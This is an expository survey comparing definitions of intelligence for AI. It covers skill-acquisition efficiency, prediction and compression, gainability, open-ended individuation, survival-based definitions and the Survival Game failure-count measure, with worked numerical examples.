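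S′ can only be approximately constant, because S would pass any limit if it kept rising at the same rate, and a finite system eventually has to forget some things to make room for others. S′ also measures results, although adaptation is supposed to be an attempt. If the delivery robot moves to another city, its score will drop however sensibly it adjusts, and S′ will be negative for a while. The rate of improvement is evidence of intelligence only when the environment is stable enough for good adjustments to raise S, and when the systems being compared have had similar opportunities to learn.

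Wang accepts that every test must use particular problems and that choosing them introduces bias, so each test provides some evidence but none is conclusive. He expects intelligence to give only a partial ordering of systems, even among versions of NARS. Other things being equal, a version is more intelligent if it has a richer language, more rules of inference or more ways to sense and act, or if it uses time and memory more efficiently. Efficiency therefore affects how intelligent a system is, although a system must still work with too little knowledge and time to count as intelligent at all. One could also give a system an "IQ" equal to the percentage of comparable systems it outranks, but the number would change whenever someone built a new one.

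Wang thinks no common measure of intelligence is meaningful for systems designed under very different definitions. NARS and a chess program can compete at chess, but the result shows only which has more skill. He finds it easier to compare NARS with people and animals than with most AI systems, because people and animals also adapt with too little knowledge and time. This position is consistent, but if only systems built on similar principles can be ranked against NARS, then no rival's success can show that NARS is unintelligent. The case for the definition then has to rest on whether the research it guides produces systems that learn well.

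## Definitions based on learning, prediction or self-organisation

Wang's S′ measures how fast a system improves, but a system may improve quickly only because it started with more knowledge or had more to learn from. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet corrects for both by defining intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. Other researchers define it as accurate prediction, or as the process by which agents form. All three approaches seem to avoid the question of goals, because a system could learn or predict well whatever its goals.

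### Skill relative to information

Chollet distinguishes intelligence from skill, which he regards as a product of intelligence. Developers who know a task in advance can get a system to almost any level of skill at it, either by building in knowledge of the task or by supplying unlimited training data. A high score is then weak evidence that the system can cope with anything else. But if two systems start with similar knowledge and get similar practice at unfamiliar tasks, the one that becomes more skilled is, by Chollet's definition, more intelligent.

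In his formal version, the intelligent system writes a "skill program" that responds to situations in a task. During training, the task scores each response and returns feedback, which the system uses to revise the program. During evaluation, the final program responds to new situations, and the system can no longer change it. When engineers train a neural network to play a game, for example, the training algorithm is the intelligent system and the finished network is the skill program.

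Chollet measures knowledge and practice in bits, using Kolmogorov complexity. Let s be the shortest program that performs a task at the required level of skill. K(s) is its length, and K(s | x) is the length of the shortest program that produces s when it has x to work from. He then defines three quantities as fractions of K(s):

priors P = [K(s) − K(s | initial system)] / K(s)

experience E = Σ [K(s | system now) − K(s | system now, new data)] / K(s), summed over the training steps

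generalisation difficulty G = K(s | initial system, best simple program) / K(s)

P is the share of the solution that the system contains at the start. E is the relevant information that training offers, counting only what is new to the system at each step. The "best simple program" in G is the shortest one that does as well as possible on the training situations, so G is the share of the solution that training and built-in knowledge leave uncovered. The intelligence of the system is

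I = average over tasks of [ω · θ · Σ p(C) · G / (P + E)]

The sum covers every course of training C after which the system reaches the required skill θ, and p(C) is the probability of that course. The weight ω is the value the evaluator places on reaching that skill.

Suppose the shortest solution to a task is 1,000 bits long and two learners each have 100 bits of it built in. Both take a course of ten lessons, each containing 40 relevant bits, and repeat it until they can do the task. The fast learner absorbs each lesson the first time and finishes after 10 lessons. The slow learner retains only 4 bits of a lesson each time, so it has to take the course ten times, for a total of 100 lessons.

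The fast learner's experience is 10 × 40 = 400 bits. For the slow learner, each lesson contains 40 new bits the first time, 36 the second time, and so on down to 4. That makes 220 bits per lesson and 2,200 bits in all. In both cases, the lessons and the built-in knowledge leave 500 bits uncovered. The table adds a third system whose designers have built in the whole solution.

| | P | E | G | G / (P + E) |
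|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast learner | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| Slow learner | 0.1 | 2.2 | 0.5 | 0.22 |
| Solution built in | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three systems can do the task equally well, but the fast learner scores 4.6 times as much as the slow one, and the third system scores zero. Giving the fast learner the other 90 lessons would not change its score, because they would contain nothing new.

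Chollet's measure divides by the information a system uses, but counts only training that leads to the required skill. A system that learns almost nothing therefore gets no credit for using very little data. This largely avoids the problem with dividing by energy, which favoured picking a route at random.

The role of G is harder to defend. Chollet includes it because he thinks intelligence means preparing for an uncertain future, and the simplest rule for the past may leave out something the future requires. In his example, a learner sees that the point −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true". The short rule "true if above zero" fits both but mislabels the next point, −0.1, which is "true". A longer program that stores the examples and copies the label of the nearest one gets it right. But if −0.1 had been "false", the results would have been reversed, so the example doesn't show which strategy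 is better in general.

Taken literally, the formula also gives no credit for learning a task whose simplest explanation is the correct one, since G is then 0. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 and works out the rule would get no credit, although Legg and Hutter treat this as a sign of intelligence. Finding the simplest rule can be extremely hard, and no program can do it in every case, so it seems wrong not to count it.

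### Who chooses the tasks

Chollet rejects a universal scale of intelligence. He compares the human mind to the human body, which can run, swim and climb mountains on Earth but is unfit for almost everywhere else in the universe. People are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than one of the simplest rules a computer could follow. He therefore ties intelligence to a chosen range of tasks and recommends tasks that matter to people. A fair test would assume only the knowledge that humans seem to be born with, about objects, agents with goals, small numbers and basic geometry. He designed the ARC benchmark on these principles.

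Chollet's definition still rests on achieving goals, although it does not count success that the designers supplied. A scoring function defines success on each task. The evaluator sets the required level of skill and the value of each task, and Chollet calls the value of one range of tasks over another "entirely subjective". He also assumes that the system has the goal of producing skilled programs, and says that he does not try to model why it should. He mentions survival only as a possible extra term for settings where gaining experience is dangerous.

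Chen objects that children learn better than adults, so intelligence defined as learning efficiency would decline with age. Chollet's formula makes the problem worse, because whatever an adult already knows about a task counts as prior knowledge and lowers the score. Chollet could accept this, since he wants to separate the ability to learn from what someone has learned, but his definition then differs from what people ordinarily mean by "intelligence".

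Chen also points out that learning curves can cross. One student may quickly master 90 per cent of a subject and then slow down, while another starts slowly but is faster over the last tenth. Chollet's method compares learners at a fixed level of skill, which gives a definite answer for each level, but the first student might win if that level is 80 per cent and the second if it is 99.

In the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), one speaker doubts that the whole everyday notion of intelligence reduces to skill-acquisition efficiency, but finds it hard to deny that such efficiency is one manifestation of it. That seems about right, and Chollet doesn't claim to have found the one true definition.

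### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) keep Chollet's emphasis on learning but reject his use of humans as the standard. They want researchers to aim for a system that could learn to outperform people at any task people can do, and could also learn useful tasks that people cannot do. They would measure progress towards it by how quickly a system acquires new skills.

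Goldfeder and colleagues propose this as a replacement for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term they consider confused because people are not general either. Magnus Carlsen is widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, yet he loses to programs that are not particularly hard to write. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, disagrees with this view, arguing that a brain could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains have limited memory, time and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

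They ask that a definition be feasible, consistent and possible to assess. They say universal intelligence is not feasible because no system with finite resources could do well in every computable environment. A scale can rank systems even if none of them can reach the top, so this would be a good objection only to universal intelligence as an engineering target. They also criticise Chollet for calling human-like intelligence "general" while admitting that it is general only in a limited sense, which is mostly a complaint about his choice of word.

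Goldfeder and colleagues argue for specialisation on the grounds that resources spent on one task are not available for another, and that tasks can interfere with each other when a single network learns them together. They cite AlphaFold, a system built to predict the structures of proteins, and conclude that the AI that folds proteins should not be the one that folds laundry. AlphaFold shows how well a specialist can perform, but not that a broader system with more resources would do worse. They also allow that a broad system might match the specialist if it developed specialised parts. This exception makes their claim hard to test, because almost any successful general system could count as a collection of specialists.

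Measuring speed alone also brings back the problem that Chollet tried to solve. A system that has learned a thousand card games will probably pick up another one very quickly. Chollet would attribute much of that speed to prior knowledge, whereas Goldfeder and colleagues would rate the system as a fast learner. This suits their purpose, since they want useful systems and recommend giving them broad knowledge by training on unlabelled data. They don't say whether to measure speed in hours or in examples, and a faster computer would reduce only the hours.

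They restrict the tasks outside human ability to those with "utility", because there are infinitely many useless ones. They leave utility undefined, mention economic value and social agreement as candidates, and regard the choice as largely separate from their argument. But if intelligence is the ability to learn useful tasks quickly, someone has to decide which tasks are useful before anyone can measure intelligence. The definition therefore still depends on a goal, much as Chollet's does, and it gives even less guidance about how to choose one.

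### Prediction and compression

Prediction seems to need less from an evaluator, because a forecast can be checked against what happens. AIXI combines a predictor with a reward to pursue, and a definition based on prediction keeps only the predictor. Computer scientists often express the same idea in terms of compression, which means storing data in fewer bits without losing any of it.

Suppose a weather station sends one of four reports each day. If its operators know nothing about the climate, they can give each report a two-bit code. But if they know that half the days are sunny, a quarter cloudy, an eighth rainy and an eighth snowy, they can save space by giving the common reports shorter codes. The ideal code length for a report with probability p is −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit for a probability of 1/2 and 3 bits for 1/8.

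| Report | How often it occurs | Code from a good forecast | Code from a bad forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun | 1/2 | 0 (1 bit) | 110 (3 bits) |
| Cloud | 1/4 | 10 (2 bits) | 111 (3 bits) |
| Rain | 1/8 | 110 (3 bits) | 10 (2 bits) |
| Snow | 1/8 | 111 (3 bits) | 0 (1 bit) |
| Average length | | 1.75 bits | 2.625 bits |

Over 1,000 days, the good forecast needs about 1,750 bits, the plain two-bit code 2,000, and the bad forecast, which expects snow half the time, about 2,625. Every improvement in the forecast saves bits. A code also implies a forecast, since a code of n bits amounts to a prediction with probability 2^(−n). Someone who saw only the first code could work out that the station expects sun on half of all days.

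The same holds for text. If a language model gives three successive words the probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the probability of the sequence is 1/64 and its ideal code is 6 bits long. Arithmetic coding turns such probabilities into an actual code at most 2 bits longer than the ideal, however long the text. Developers train language models to minimise the sum of −log₂ p over the training text (up to a choice of units). As Delétang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, this amounts to training the models to compress as much as possible.

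Getting a predictor out of a compressor is harder. Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026), in *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression*, prove that the two are equivalent to within 2 bits if the compressor preserves order, so that texts in alphabetical order get codes in numerical order. Arithmetic coding does this. Other compressors may be perfect and still yield no good predictor that runs in reasonable time, provided that one-way functions (easy to compute but too hard to reverse) exist, as most cryptographers believe.

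Prediction can be harder than compression when a machine has limited time, as all real machines do, so the popular claim that the two are the same needs qualifying. Suppose a file contains a million random-looking digits followed by the short secret key that generated them. A compressor that sees the whole file can store just the key and regenerate the digits from it. A predictor has to guess each digit before reaching the key, and if the generator is good, it can do no better than chance.

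Some evidence links compression to what people call intelligence. In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024), Huang and colleagues used language models to compress collections of text. According to Mazor and colleagues, Huang's team found that the models that compressed best also tended to do best on tests of knowledge and reasoning. Because all the systems were language models, the result supports compression as a way to compare such models more than as a definition of intelligence for every kind of machine.

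Definitions based on prediction also assume a goal, though a very minimal one: the system should give high probability to what actually happens. This standard is the same for everyone, but the evaluator still chooses the data, and a model that predicts English text well may be useless for earthquakes. The measure also gives every bit equal weight, so a system predicting video could save more bits by modelling the flicker of leaves than by foreseeing that a car is about to turn. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that systems should predict a compact summary of how a scene develops instead of every pixel. But accuracy alone does not determine which details belong in that summary, so another criterion is needed.

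### Whether gain is a goal under another name

Chen thinks prediction comes closest of the existing definitions, partly because it is simple and easy to test. It also fits IQ tests, many of which involve continuing a sequence. His main objection is that prediction does not explain how people act on what they foresee. If two people foresee rain and only one takes an umbrella, they are equally intelligent by this definition. Someone who realises halfway to school that he will be late has made a good prediction, but the prediction itself gives him no reason to run. A weather forecasting system would also count as intelligent, which few people would accept.

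Choosing what to do requires values as well as predictions. The weather table gives a one-in-four chance of rain or snow. Suppose carrying an umbrella has a penalty of 2 points and getting wet has a penalty of 10. Leaving the umbrella at home then has an expected penalty of 2.5, so it is better to take it. For someone who has the same forecast but minds getting wet half as much, the expected penalty is 1.25, so it is better to leave it.

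Chen's revision, the Extended Predictive Hypothesis, defines intelligence as "the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from that prediction". He divides prediction into spontaneous and reactive. Spontaneous prediction is slower and needs no outside trigger, as when someone plans a trip or forms a hypothesis. People revise these predictions as evidence comes in. Reactive prediction is quick and relies on familiar patterns, as when someone recognises that a pen is about to roll off a table.

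He calls the ability to benefit "gainability" and divides it into thinking of possible actions, which is how he accounts for creativity, and assigning a value to the situations those actions would lead to. In his example, two people foresee a good olive harvest. One uses less oil until the price falls, and the other reserves the olive presses and makes a fortune renting them out. The benefit has to come from acting on the prediction, so a lucky lottery win does not count.

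Gain assigns values to situations, as a utility function does, so it amounts to a goal. Chen nearly accepts this when he writes that an intelligent subject must have the motivation to benefit. He allows the benefit to go to others, as when someone makes sacrifices for a family or a country, so the goal need not be self-interested or include survival. But he requires the values to belong to the subject itself, which is a stronger assumption than Legg and Hutter make, because they let the environment determine what earns reward.

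He concludes from this requirement that current commercial AI agents do not qualify, partly because they have no concept of their own benefit. But his proposed test doesn't check for one. He imagines a laundry robot in a simulated world and would measure its gainability by how wet the clothes are at the end. Dry clothes benefit the owner, and the experimenter has decided that they count as success, so a robot with no values of its own could get a perfect score.

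Some earlier supporters of the predictive view left benefit out of their definitions because it depends on the observer. For instance, whether an animal is clever to lick its wounds depends on whether one believes that licking heals or infects them. Chen answers that the ordinary concept of intelligence already includes beliefs and desires. That is a fair reply about desires, but whether licking helps is an empirical question.

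The bigger difficulty is that he gives no rule for combining accuracy with gain, so the laundry test would produce two separate scores. He says that someone who thinks of many possible actions may be highly intelligent even if their predictions are poor, but it is unclear how to rank that person against a cautious forecaster who is nearly always right and has few ideas.

### Agents and goals that form together

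All the definitions so far start with a system that already exists and has a recognisable task. In *Open Ended Intelligence*, Weinbaum and Veitas (2015) think this leaves out the most interesting part. They criticise the standard picture, in which an agent exchanges actions and observations with an environment, for taking three things as given.

The first is the agent and its abilities. Real agents develop from something simpler, and Weinbaum and Veitas argue that this development may itself be intelligent. The second is the boundary between agent and environment, which has to form before the agent can act on the environment or observe it. The third is the goal. A goal gives a system a problem to solve, but Weinbaum and Veitas think general intelligence begins earlier, in working out what the problems are.

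They also argue that a universal goal would be absurd, because any action that served some goals would damage others. This does not refute Legg and Hutter, because their formula puts opposite goals in separate environments, and the agent learns from its rewards which one it faces. They also claim that the standard definition excludes environments with other intelligent agents. This seems wrong, because a program can include another agent in the environment if that agent's behaviour is computable. But they are right that the standard picture cannot describe an agent that comes into existence, merges with another or acquires its first goal.

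Their alternative treats intelligence as a process of "individuation", a term they take from the French philosopher Gilbert Simondon, who used it for the way an individual becomes distinct from its surroundings. The process starts with many "agents", in the very broad sense of elements that affect one another. Some happen to interact more often than others. If frequent interaction makes further interaction more likely, a loose cluster turns into a lasting one with a boundary. For example, people at a gathering who speak different languages will soon talk mostly to those they understand, and groups form without anyone planning them.

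Later, the members of a cluster may come to depend on one another so closely that together they sustain it. Weinbaum and Veitas do not think that an individual begins at this point or that its basic value is self-preservation, though many researchers would say both. They think that most individuals have "fluid identities", which change gradually and may eventually become something quite different. They also think that values form along with the individual, and compare this to a market in which buyers and sellers start with very different prices for the same goods. As people learn what others are paying, the prices converge on a value that nobody set in advance. A value becomes part of an individual's identity once the individual keeps it within a stable range.

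Under this definition, nobody sets the goal, at least at first. There may be many goals, and they can conflict and change. An individual may come to value survival, but the process does not require it, because breaking up an old structure can be part of becoming more intelligent, as when people replace one scientific theory with a better one.

This makes the concept of intelligence very broad. Weinbaum and Veitas regard natural evolution as the clearest case of general intelligence, although Wang and Yudkowsky both designed their definitions partly to exclude it or rate it low. They also credit stars and rivers with a limited amount of intelligence. This breadth is a serious drawback by Carnap's standard of similarity. A defender could reply that the word now refers to the origin of intelligent systems, but that would be a theory of where intelligence comes from, not a definition of it.

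### What could be measured without a goal

Weinbaum and Veitas suggest two quantities, both based on entropy, which is the average number of bits needed to describe the state of something. The first, integration, measures how far the members of a group depend on one another. It is the sum of the members' separate entropies minus the entropy of the whole group:

I(P) = Σ H(pᵢ) − H(P)

The second, operational complexity, is meant to capture how varied the group's behaviour is. To calculate it, one splits the group in two and measures how many bits of information the state of one part provides about the other. One then averages the results for all splits of the same size and adds up the averages for the different sizes.

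Take four lamps, each of which is on half the time, so that each has an entropy of 1 bit:

| Arrangement | Entropy of the whole | Integration | Operational complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All independent | 4 bits | 0 | 0 |
| Two pairs, each on its own switch | 2 bits | 2 | 2.33 |
| All on one switch | 1 bit | 3 | 2 |

Weinbaum and Veitas want a balance between the two quantities. A group whose members all do the same thing is highly integrated but has little variety, and a group of unrelated members has no unity. They don't say how to combine the two quantities, so we can't tell whether the pairs or the single switch should rank higher. Their formula also contradicts their explanation. They write that independent agents have the highest operational complexity, but by the formula such agents have none, because no part of the group carries information about another.

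The lamps also show that a system can score well on both measures without being clever, since two switches are enough. The formulas measure whether the lamps go on and off together, but cannot distinguish lamps that influence each other from lamps that merely share a cause. Weinbaum and Veitas acknowledge that their measures miss the two-way exchange of signals that coordination requires and what the signals mean to their recipients. They are not sure that the process can be measured in general, and they expect its results to be hard to predict and therefore hard to use.

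Their approach might still help with the narrower problem of tracking which cells in the grid belong to the agent, which Orseau and Ring's definition requires. The approach defines a cluster index, which is the integration within a group divided by the information the group shares with everything else. A value far above 1 indicates a distinct unit. An observer could recalculate the index as the grid changes and follow the cluster with the highest value. Judging how well that cluster was doing would still require a utility function, such as the one Orseau and Ring chose for the heart.

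## Intelligence as the ability to survive in hostile environments

The heart in Orseau and Ring's grid matters only because they chose a utility function that rewards keeping it intact. Some researchers think survival is the one goal that nobody has to choose. If they are right, defining intelligence as the ability to survive would remove the need for an evaluator, a customer or a programmer to supply the goal, as the other definitions require. Bruiger (2021) states this position in *What Is Intelligence in the Context of AGI?*: "Biologically, intelligence is the ability to survive."

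### A goal that nobody has to supply

Organisms that fail to keep themselves alive disappear, so the ones we find have bodies and habits that tend to keep them alive. No designer gave them this aim. A forum post, *Thoughts On The Relationship Between Life and Intelligence*, argues more generally that intelligence requires goals, and that in a universe without purposes, goals can arise only through living systems and natural selection. A system that aims to survive makes it more likely that a system with that aim will exist later.

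This goal also needs no examiner to enforce it. An agent that controls its own reward signal can give itself the maximum reward, but a robot that rigged its battery gauge to always show a full charge would still stop when the battery ran out.

An agent that has to survive can also be harmed by its errors. A chess program is in the same condition after losing a game as after winning one. Bruiger argues that events matter to an organism because its life depends on its surroundings. Without such dependence, he says, a machine is only a tool, and its intelligence belongs to the people who made it. He adds that the tester wants the agent to win the game, while the agent may be using the game to pursue its own goals. A hungry rat in a maze, for example, is looking for food, and solves the experimenter's puzzle only because the food is at the end of it.

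Bruiger's account can also explain why general intelligence is uncommon. In stable conditions, natural selection favours automatic responses that work reliably in one setting. Unstable conditions favour more general abilities, but these require a lot of brain tissue, which uses a lot of energy, and most species do well enough without them.

This is a strong case for thinking that intelligence arose because it helped organisms survive, but it is weaker as a definition of intelligence. Bruiger accepts that all living things are "tautologically successful, therefore intelligent", and that reflexes and instincts are no less intelligent if they serve the organism. If every living thing is intelligent simply because it is alive, the definition cannot rank a crow as more intelligent than a clam.

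### Ashby's essential variables

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby made the idea more exact in *Design for a Brain* (1952). He used "essential variables" to mean quantities that must stay within certain limits for an animal to live, such as its temperature and blood sugar. He called behaviour adaptive if it keeps these variables within their limits. His example was a kitten by a fire, which may paw at the embers at first but learns with experience to sit where it is warm and to move as the fire grows or dies down.

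Ashby built a machine, the homeostat, to show how this could work. It had four connected units, each with a pivoted magnet whose position represented an essential variable. The position of each magnet affected the currents in the other units, so pushing one magnet disturbed all four. If a magnet swung too far from the centre, a switch in its unit moved to another of 25 positions, which randomly changed how the unit responded to the incoming currents. The switches kept moving until all four magnets settled near the centre. When Ashby reversed a connection, the machine searched again for a stable arrangement.

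Four switches with 25 positions each give 25⁴ = 390,625 combinations. If one in 50 were stable, random search would fail 49 times on average before finding a stable one. The homeostat can keep searching after each failure because a magnet that swings too far does no damage. An animal cannot let its temperature leave the survivable range even once, so it needs a signal such as pain to start the search before that happens.

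The homeostat also shows that the claim about designers is harder to apply to machines than to animals. Ashby chose the limits, and the machine was not harmed when a magnet crossed them.

### Genes, designers and successful lives

In *Outline for a Theory of Intelligence*, Albus (1991) wants one theory to cover everything from a thermostat to Einstein. He writes that intelligence requires, at a minimum, the ability to sense the environment, make decisions and control action. In its advanced forms, it enables a creature to "survive, prosper, and reproduce in a complex and often hostile environment".

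But in Albus's theory, the ultimate goal of living creatures is to propagate their genes, not to survive. For machines, designers, programmers and operators set the ultimate goal. In both cases, the goal comes from outside the system. By Albus's standard, a salmon that dies after spawning has succeeded, while one that lives longer by staying at sea has failed. Natural selection therefore favors an individual's survival only as far as it helps reproduction.

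Kevin Warwick, a British professor of cybernetics, made survival part of the definition when he called intelligence "the mental ability to sustain successful life". Legg and Hutter found the phrase in a 2003 newspaper article. The word "mental" usefully excludes physical means of survival, such as a tortoise's shell. "Successful" is harder to interpret. If it only means that life continues, it adds nothing, and if it means more, someone has to specify what makes a life successful.

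### Robots that have to recharge

Luc Steels, who founded the AI laboratory at the University of Brussels, applied the idea to robots. *The artificial life roots of artificial intelligence* (1994) defines success for his branch of AI as building physical agents that can maximise their self-preservation in a changing environment. *When are robots intelligent autonomous agents?* (1995) relates intelligence to whether a system's behaviour contributes to its self-maintenance. The behaviour becomes more intelligent, and the system copes with more pressures from its surroundings, when it can create and use representations.

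In *The origins of intelligence in artificial systems*, Steels describes a small ecosystem built on these ideas. The robots were made of Lego and electronics, had about a dozen sensors each, and recharged by sliding into a charging station. Lamps in boxes acted as "parasites" that drained energy from the same supply. A robot could temporarily disable a lamp by pushing against its box. The robots also competed with each other for energy, but Steels designed the ecosystem so that no robot could survive alone.

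To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the station receives 10 units of energy a minute, each robot needs 4, and the lamps take 8 at full strength. That leaves 2, so a robot that stays in the station slowly runs down. If it leaves to push the boxes, the lamps may recover before it has finished charging. Two robots can take turns, because with the lamps off there is enough energy for both.

Steels used the ecosystem to study how cooperation and language might develop among robots that have to be selfish to survive. By Carnap's standard of fruitfulness, this is the best argument for the survival view. A single need can give a robot a reason to find the station, recognise the lamps and cooperate, without an engineer writing a separate reward for each. But Steels and his colleagues built the station, the lamps and the robots, so self-preservation was their goal for the robots. A flat battery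 also isn't permanent, because the robot is easy to revive.

In *Homeostasis and Soft Robotics in the Design of Feeling Machines* (2019), Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio observe that definitions of intelligence based on achieving goals leave open whose goals they are. They propose that an intelligent agent should have an overarching goal of preserving itself. Their model is homeostasis, the process that keeps a living body's internal state compatible with life. In their view, feelings are the mental expression of that state and help an animal judge what to do. A machine with a soft, vulnerable body and many sensors could have something similar to feelings, because it could evaluate its actions by their effects on its own condition.

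Man and Damasio expect such machines to function better across a range of environments, but their article is a proposal and doesn't test this prediction. A fair test would compare robots that regulate their own condition with otherwise similar robots that pursue an ordinary reward.

Bruiger doubts that a vulnerable body would be enough. An organism consists of cells that maintain themselves, but even a self-repairing robot might have parts that cannot. He thinks reproducing an organism's independence might require something like natural selection, in which generations of robots would be destroyed. The resulting machine might have goals that conflict with its programmer's.

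### Fatal and adversarial environments

People use "hostile" both for places where mistakes are deadly and for places where someone is trying to harm the agent. An environment is fatal if some errors permanently end the agent's ability to act. It is adversarial if it contains something that acts against the agent. Either can occur without the other:

| | Nothing acts against the agent | Something acts against the agent |
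|---|---|---|
| The agent can recover from any error | Guessing coin tosses | A friendly game of chess |
| Some errors are final | Crossing thin ice | Escaping from a predator |

An agent can learn only so much by trial and error in an environment where mistakes can be fatal. If an explorer tries 50 unfamiliar plants and each has a 2 per cent chance of being deadly, the chance of surviving them all is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36 per cent. The explorer would do better to watch what other animals eat, or to infer whether a plant is dangerous from its resemblance to another. An agent in the coin game can learn everything by experiment because a wrong guess only loses it a dollar.

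Predictable behavior is dangerous when an adversary can learn it. For example, a delivery robot might have a choice of two bridges. If bad weather makes the first unsafe on one day in ten and the second on three days in ten, the robot should always take the first. But if a saboteur studies the robot's habits and can trap one bridge each day, a robot that always takes the first will soon be destroyed. If it chose a bridge at random, it would have an even chance of avoiding the trap each day.

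In Albus's discussion of communication, an enemy can change whether a message is worth sending. He says that the benefit of a message to its sender is the value of the receiver's action minus the danger that an enemy will intercept it. If an alarm call brings help worth 5 points, and an enemy who hears it would do 40 points of harm, the call is worth making when the chance of interception is 10 per cent (5 − 4 = 1) but not when it is 20 per cent (5 − 8 = −3).

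Robots in Steels's ecosystem face two kinds of pressure. The lamps drain energy regardless of the robots' plans, while another robot may take a place at the charging station. A robot could cope well with one pressure and badly with the other, so "the ability to survive in hostile environments" covers at least two abilities, and a definition would have to specify how much each counts.

### The Survival Game

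In *Evaluating Intelligence via Trial and Error*, Zhan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried to use survival to measure intelligence. They imagine the members of a species waiting outside a room. Each goes in and answers a question. Any member who answers wrongly vanishes, and the species passes if one member answers correctly before the population runs out.

To apply the idea to other tasks, Zhan and colleagues drop the limit on population size. Their Survival Game counts X, the number of failures before a system finds the correct answer. X varies from one question to another, so they look at its distribution. A lower average and a smaller variance, which measures how widely the counts are spread, indicate higher intelligence. They distinguish three levels:

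- *Limited*: the average and the variance are both infinite.
- *Capable*: the average is finite but the variance is infinite.
- *Autonomous*: both are finite, so the system can reliably find answers without supervision.

Which level a system reaches depends on how quickly long runs of failures become rare. Suppose the probability of exactly k failures is C/kᵃ, where C is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is called a power law, and Zhan and colleagues call a the decay rate. To calculate the average, one multiplies each k by its probability and adds up the results:

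average = C · Σ k/kᵃ = C · Σ 1/kᵃ⁻¹

A sum of this form is finite only if the exponent is greater than 1, so a has to be greater than 2. When a is exactly 2, the sum is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows slowly but without limit. The variance requires the average of k², which is C · Σ 1/kᵃ⁻² and is finite only if a is greater than 3.

The next table shows what this means when a system can fail only a limited number of times. It covers only questions that the system gets wrong at first.

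| Decay rate a | Average, up to 100 failures | Average, up to 1 million | Variance, up to 100 failures | Variance, up to 1 million | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 7.7 | 766 | 219 | 255 million | Limited |
| 2.5 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 11 | 1,486 | Capable |
| 3.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.9 | Autonomous |

With a decay rate of 1.5, a few extremely long runs of failures dominate the average, and raising the limit makes the average much worse. At 2.5, the average stabilizes, but occasional long runs of failures still increase the variance. At 3.5, raising the limit hardly changes the average or the variance.

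In practice, every list of possible answers is finite, so the true average and variance are always finite too. Zhan and colleagues therefore treat the number of failures as infinite when it approaches the number needed to try every possibility. They compare such a search to a monkey typing at random until it produces the works of Shakespeare. Treating the number as infinite is reasonable for a search that long, but strange for a test with ten possible answers, where nobody needs to fail more than nine times.

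### What the tests found

Checking every attempt would often take too much work, especially for tasks such as mathematical proofs. Zhan and colleagues therefore count the failures before a system reaches one reference answer, usually written by a person. They assume that this number is proportional to the number of failures before any correct answer, in which case the decay rate would be the same. They say they have not verified this assumption.

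Zhan and colleagues had each system score every possible answer, rather than make repeated attempts in the ordinary sense, and counted how many wrong answers scored higher than the reference answer. In the language tasks, they gave a model the question and the beginning of a human's answer, then counted the words it scored above the human's next word. They tested language models with up to about 72 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training.

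| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Recognising handwritten digits | Limited for a linear classifier, Capable for a simple neural network, close to Autonomous for a convolutional network |
| Classifying photographs and matching them to descriptions | Limited, with decay rates of about 1.7 or below in matching |
| Searching text | Limited, though close to Capable when matching Wikipedia titles to articles |
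| Recommending products, films, games, books, music and places | Limited, with decay rates below 1 |
| Programming exercises for beginners | Mostly Limited, approaching Capable |
| Elementary school mathematics | Limited, far from Capable |
| Competition mathematics | Limited, approaching Capable |
| Answering questions | Limited, with decay rates below 1 on a test with ten options |
| Writing in several fields and nine languages | Limited |

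Larger models generally did better, although the gains tended to shrink. Zhan and colleagues conclude that most current AI is comparable to trying every possibility, and that people need to supervise it.

That conclusion is too strong, because the language tests count many good answers as failures. If a person wrote "the cat lay on the rug" and a model ranked "mat", "sofa" and "floor" above "rug", the test would count three failures. For ordinary writing, the test measures how well a model predicts a particular author's next word. It is therefore a version of the prediction-based definitions that uses ranks instead of probabilities.

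The method also helps explain the surprising mathematics results. Zhan and colleagues infer that models can hardly add and subtract, although they do better at competition problems. But the elementary tests required the model to produce the final number, while the competition test had it continue a solution a person had begun. Many words in a written solution are easy to predict from the words before them, so the comparison doesn't show that competition problems were easier for the models.

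Another weakness is that the levels ignore questions a system gets right on its first attempt. Suppose one system gets 99 per cent of questions right first time and has a decay rate of 1.5 on the rest, which makes it Limited. Another gets only 10 per cent right first time but has a decay rate of 3.5, which makes it Autonomous. Based on the averages in the earlier table, if up to 100 failures are allowed, the first system fails about 0.08 times per question and the second about 1.1 times. If up to a million are allowed, the first fails about 7.7 times and the second still 1.1. Most users would prefer the first system if they could stop after a few attempts.

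Zhan and colleagues say that people may also fall short of the Autonomous level on some tasks, but they report no human scores. People might do badly at guessing the next word of a patent, for example.

To explain their results, they suggest that human tasks have "criticality", meaning that a small change in a question can require a completely different answer. In a legal case, for instance, one changed detail may turn murder into manslaughter. They compare this to a computer model of a sandpile, in which adding a little sand sometimes causes a large avalanche. Avalanche sizes roughly follow a power law, as the failure counts do. They infer that AI systems start from memorised answers and explore from there, without understanding the task. This may be true, but many processes produce power laws, so the similar curves are weak evidence for it.

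### The projection of 10²⁶ parameters

In February 2025, Zhan and colleagues also estimated how large a language model would have to be to reach the Autonomous level. They fitted a decay rate to models of different sizes, drew a straight line through the results on logarithmic scales, and extended it to a decay rate of 3. The line reached that rate at about 10¹⁸ parameters for mathematics, law and programming, 10²¹ for more knowledge-heavy tasks, and 10²⁶ for general internet text.

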